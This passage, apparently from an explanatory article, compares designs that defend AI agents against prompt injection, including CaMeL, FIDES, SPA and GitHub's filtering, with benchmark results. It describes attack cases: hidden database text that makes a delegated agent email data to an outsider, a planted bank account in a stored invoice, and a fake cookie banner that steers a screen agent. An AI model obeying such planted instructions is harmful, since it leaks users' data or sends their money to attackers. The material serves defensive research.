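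| Code then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in context after it has served its purpose | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The simpler patterns are easy to build but suit only narrow products. A shop's support agent could use the action selector to turn "where is my parcel?" into a link to the customer's latest order, but it could not read the order and explain the delay. Map-reduce suits sorting jobs, such as finding this month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be miscounted as an invoice.

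Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on current kinds of language models. They advise building agents for particular jobs instead. That is practical for a company automating its invoices, but it rules out an assistant that does anything its user asks, which many vendors want to sell.

### Tracking labels without fixing the whole plan

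*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft researchers. Information-flow control is an older security technique in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. FIDES labels each item as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines items, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

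Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its actions one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It hides untrusted text in variables, which a quarantined model can process. The planning model can also read a variable, but from then on the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

A team can make exceptions for answers that carry very little information. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model may act on that answer. An attacker could get a false meeting added to the calendar, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction to forward the mailbox.

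With policies on, FIDES stopped every genuine attack in AgentDojo, where 152 had succeeded against a basic agent. But with GPT-4o, it solved an average of only 50 percent of the harmless tasks across the four environments, compared with 84 percent for the basic agent without policies. The basic agent solved 42 percent under the same policies, so hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over that restricted agent roughly doubled.

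#### Counting approvals as a cost

Another Microsoft-led team (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons are unfair, because real products ask for approval before consequential actions and would not let the undefended agent run unattended. The team therefore counts the tasks an agent can finish without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks on its own. FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and the team's new agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1 percent.

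Prudentia does better partly because its planning model has access to the policies and can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again.

The argument is good for products that still use approval prompts, and it implies that a deterministic control can increase autonomy. It is weaker for products that have replaced the prompts with an action classifier, which also interrupts people less. Endorsement also concentrates the risk in one decision. A user who vouches for an email without noticing white text at the bottom has approved any instructions in that text. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would review and stop malicious actions, which is hard to accept given Anthropic's study of 1,053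 testers.

### Agents that remember, and agents that delegate

A plan fixed in advance protects one request, but an injection can stay in an agent's memory and affect the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. Even if the planning model never reads the invoice, the agent could follow a correct plan and send the money to the wrong account.

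SPA writes one complete plan for each request and checks the labels of all the data in that plan before any tool runs. It saves each result with its label and gives later planning only a description of it, such as "details of the Acme invoice", without the contents. On Tuesday, the plan can refer to the saved invoice, but the account number is still untrusted, so a strict policy rejects the payment.

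Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests for a second test.

| Test | Label checks | Harmless tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the test with single requests, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 but almost halved the number of completed tasks, which few teams would accept. The checks failed mostly because ordinary work, such as paying an invoice, requires acting on outside information. Keeping stored contents away from the planning model reduced task completion much less. When Girrens and Wang let the model read them, it solved only 3.4 percentage points more tasks. A team could therefore adopt that part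 of SPA first, though its security benefit remains unclear because the attacks in this test were not designed to exploit memory.

Agents that hand work to other agents have a related weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to three agents: a coordinator, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. They asked the agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as its user's instructions and sent both the Slack message and the email.

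The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their AgentDojo variant, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 percent without CaMeL to 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the separate channels. The extra loss in completed tasks was modest. Companies that connect several agents could separate the channels even if they don't use the rest of CaMeL.

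### Why full versions are rare in products

#### Open-ended work needs new plans

Many tasks cannot have a fixed plan because the next step depends on what the agent reads. A coding agent cannot choose which file to change until it has seen why the test failed. An assistant asked to complete today's to-do list has to read the list to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues put about 43 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks in this category, but only 5 percent of its office tasks.

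An extreme case is a request to follow the instructions in a file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL, running without policies, once handled such a request by writing a program that could call any tool the file named. The program followed its plan exactly, but the plan let the file's author choose the actions. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these tests but completed far fewer tasks.

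Planning for every possibility is hard when an agent operates a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete plans for computer tasks, with branches for events such as a cookie banner appearing. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models that react to the screen as they go.

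The attacker could also steer those agents between branches. In one demonstration, an advert contained a fake cookie banner. The plan told the agent to close any cookie banner, so it clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here because the same click might close a banner or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a compromise, SARA. The agent may read tool results and adapt its plan, but before it takes an action with real effects, a separate check determines whether the user's request and earlier authorised steps support that action. In the main tests, at most 0.63 percent of attacks succeeded. But SARA relies on a model to judge what the user authorised, so it offers no guarantee and resembles an action classifier.

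#### Somebody has to write the policies

The CaMeL paper concedes that people must write and maintain the security policies. A policy has to specify, for every tool, which recipients may get which documents, and a mistake either blocks work or leaks data. Willison wrote that he was nervous about any system that requires users to think about such policies, because he still found them hard after two decades in application security.

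A strict policy can be more annoying when it is checked late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team whose agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks the policy only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running it and, if the approval step is missing, tells the planning model so that it can add the step. SPA allows no such retries because its designers worry that a model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT's choice seems better for usability, and its feedback comes before any tool has returned untrusted text.

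Exceptions are the remaining difficulty. Legitimate work often involves new suppliers, addresses and colleagues, so a strict system has to refuse the action or ask the user. If it asks often, approval fatigue returns, and the guarantee depends on the user's attention.

### What shipped products have kept

The clearest direct adoption is in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer toolkit that added FIDES as an experimental feature in May (Microsoft, 2026). The toolkit labels content, carries the labels through tool calls and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. It still tracks information flow but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Developers have to choose the feature and set the policies, so its release does not show that many working agents use it.

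GitHub applies a simpler version to agents that work on code projects. It assigns a trust level to each issue, comment or proposed change, based on its author's relationship to the project and whether the maintainers have merged it. Software removes anything below the chosen level before the model receives it, and logs what it removed. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that code review agents read only merged content, while agents that sort issues can use a lower level that excludes first-time anonymous accounts.

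This resembles the author filter that Meta proposed and has the same drawback for projects that need reports from strangers. An attacker could also build up a history before striking. But a maintainer can understand one setting much more easily than a set of policies for every tool.

As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, its workflows also separate an agent's proposals from their effects by staging and checking every write before it takes effect. The checks limit which operations the agent can request and how many, and remove secrets from the output. The agent can still change its plan after reading an issue, but only within those limits. Chrome's critic, which this line of research partly inspired, keeps untrusted text from the model that approves actions but not from the model that plans them.
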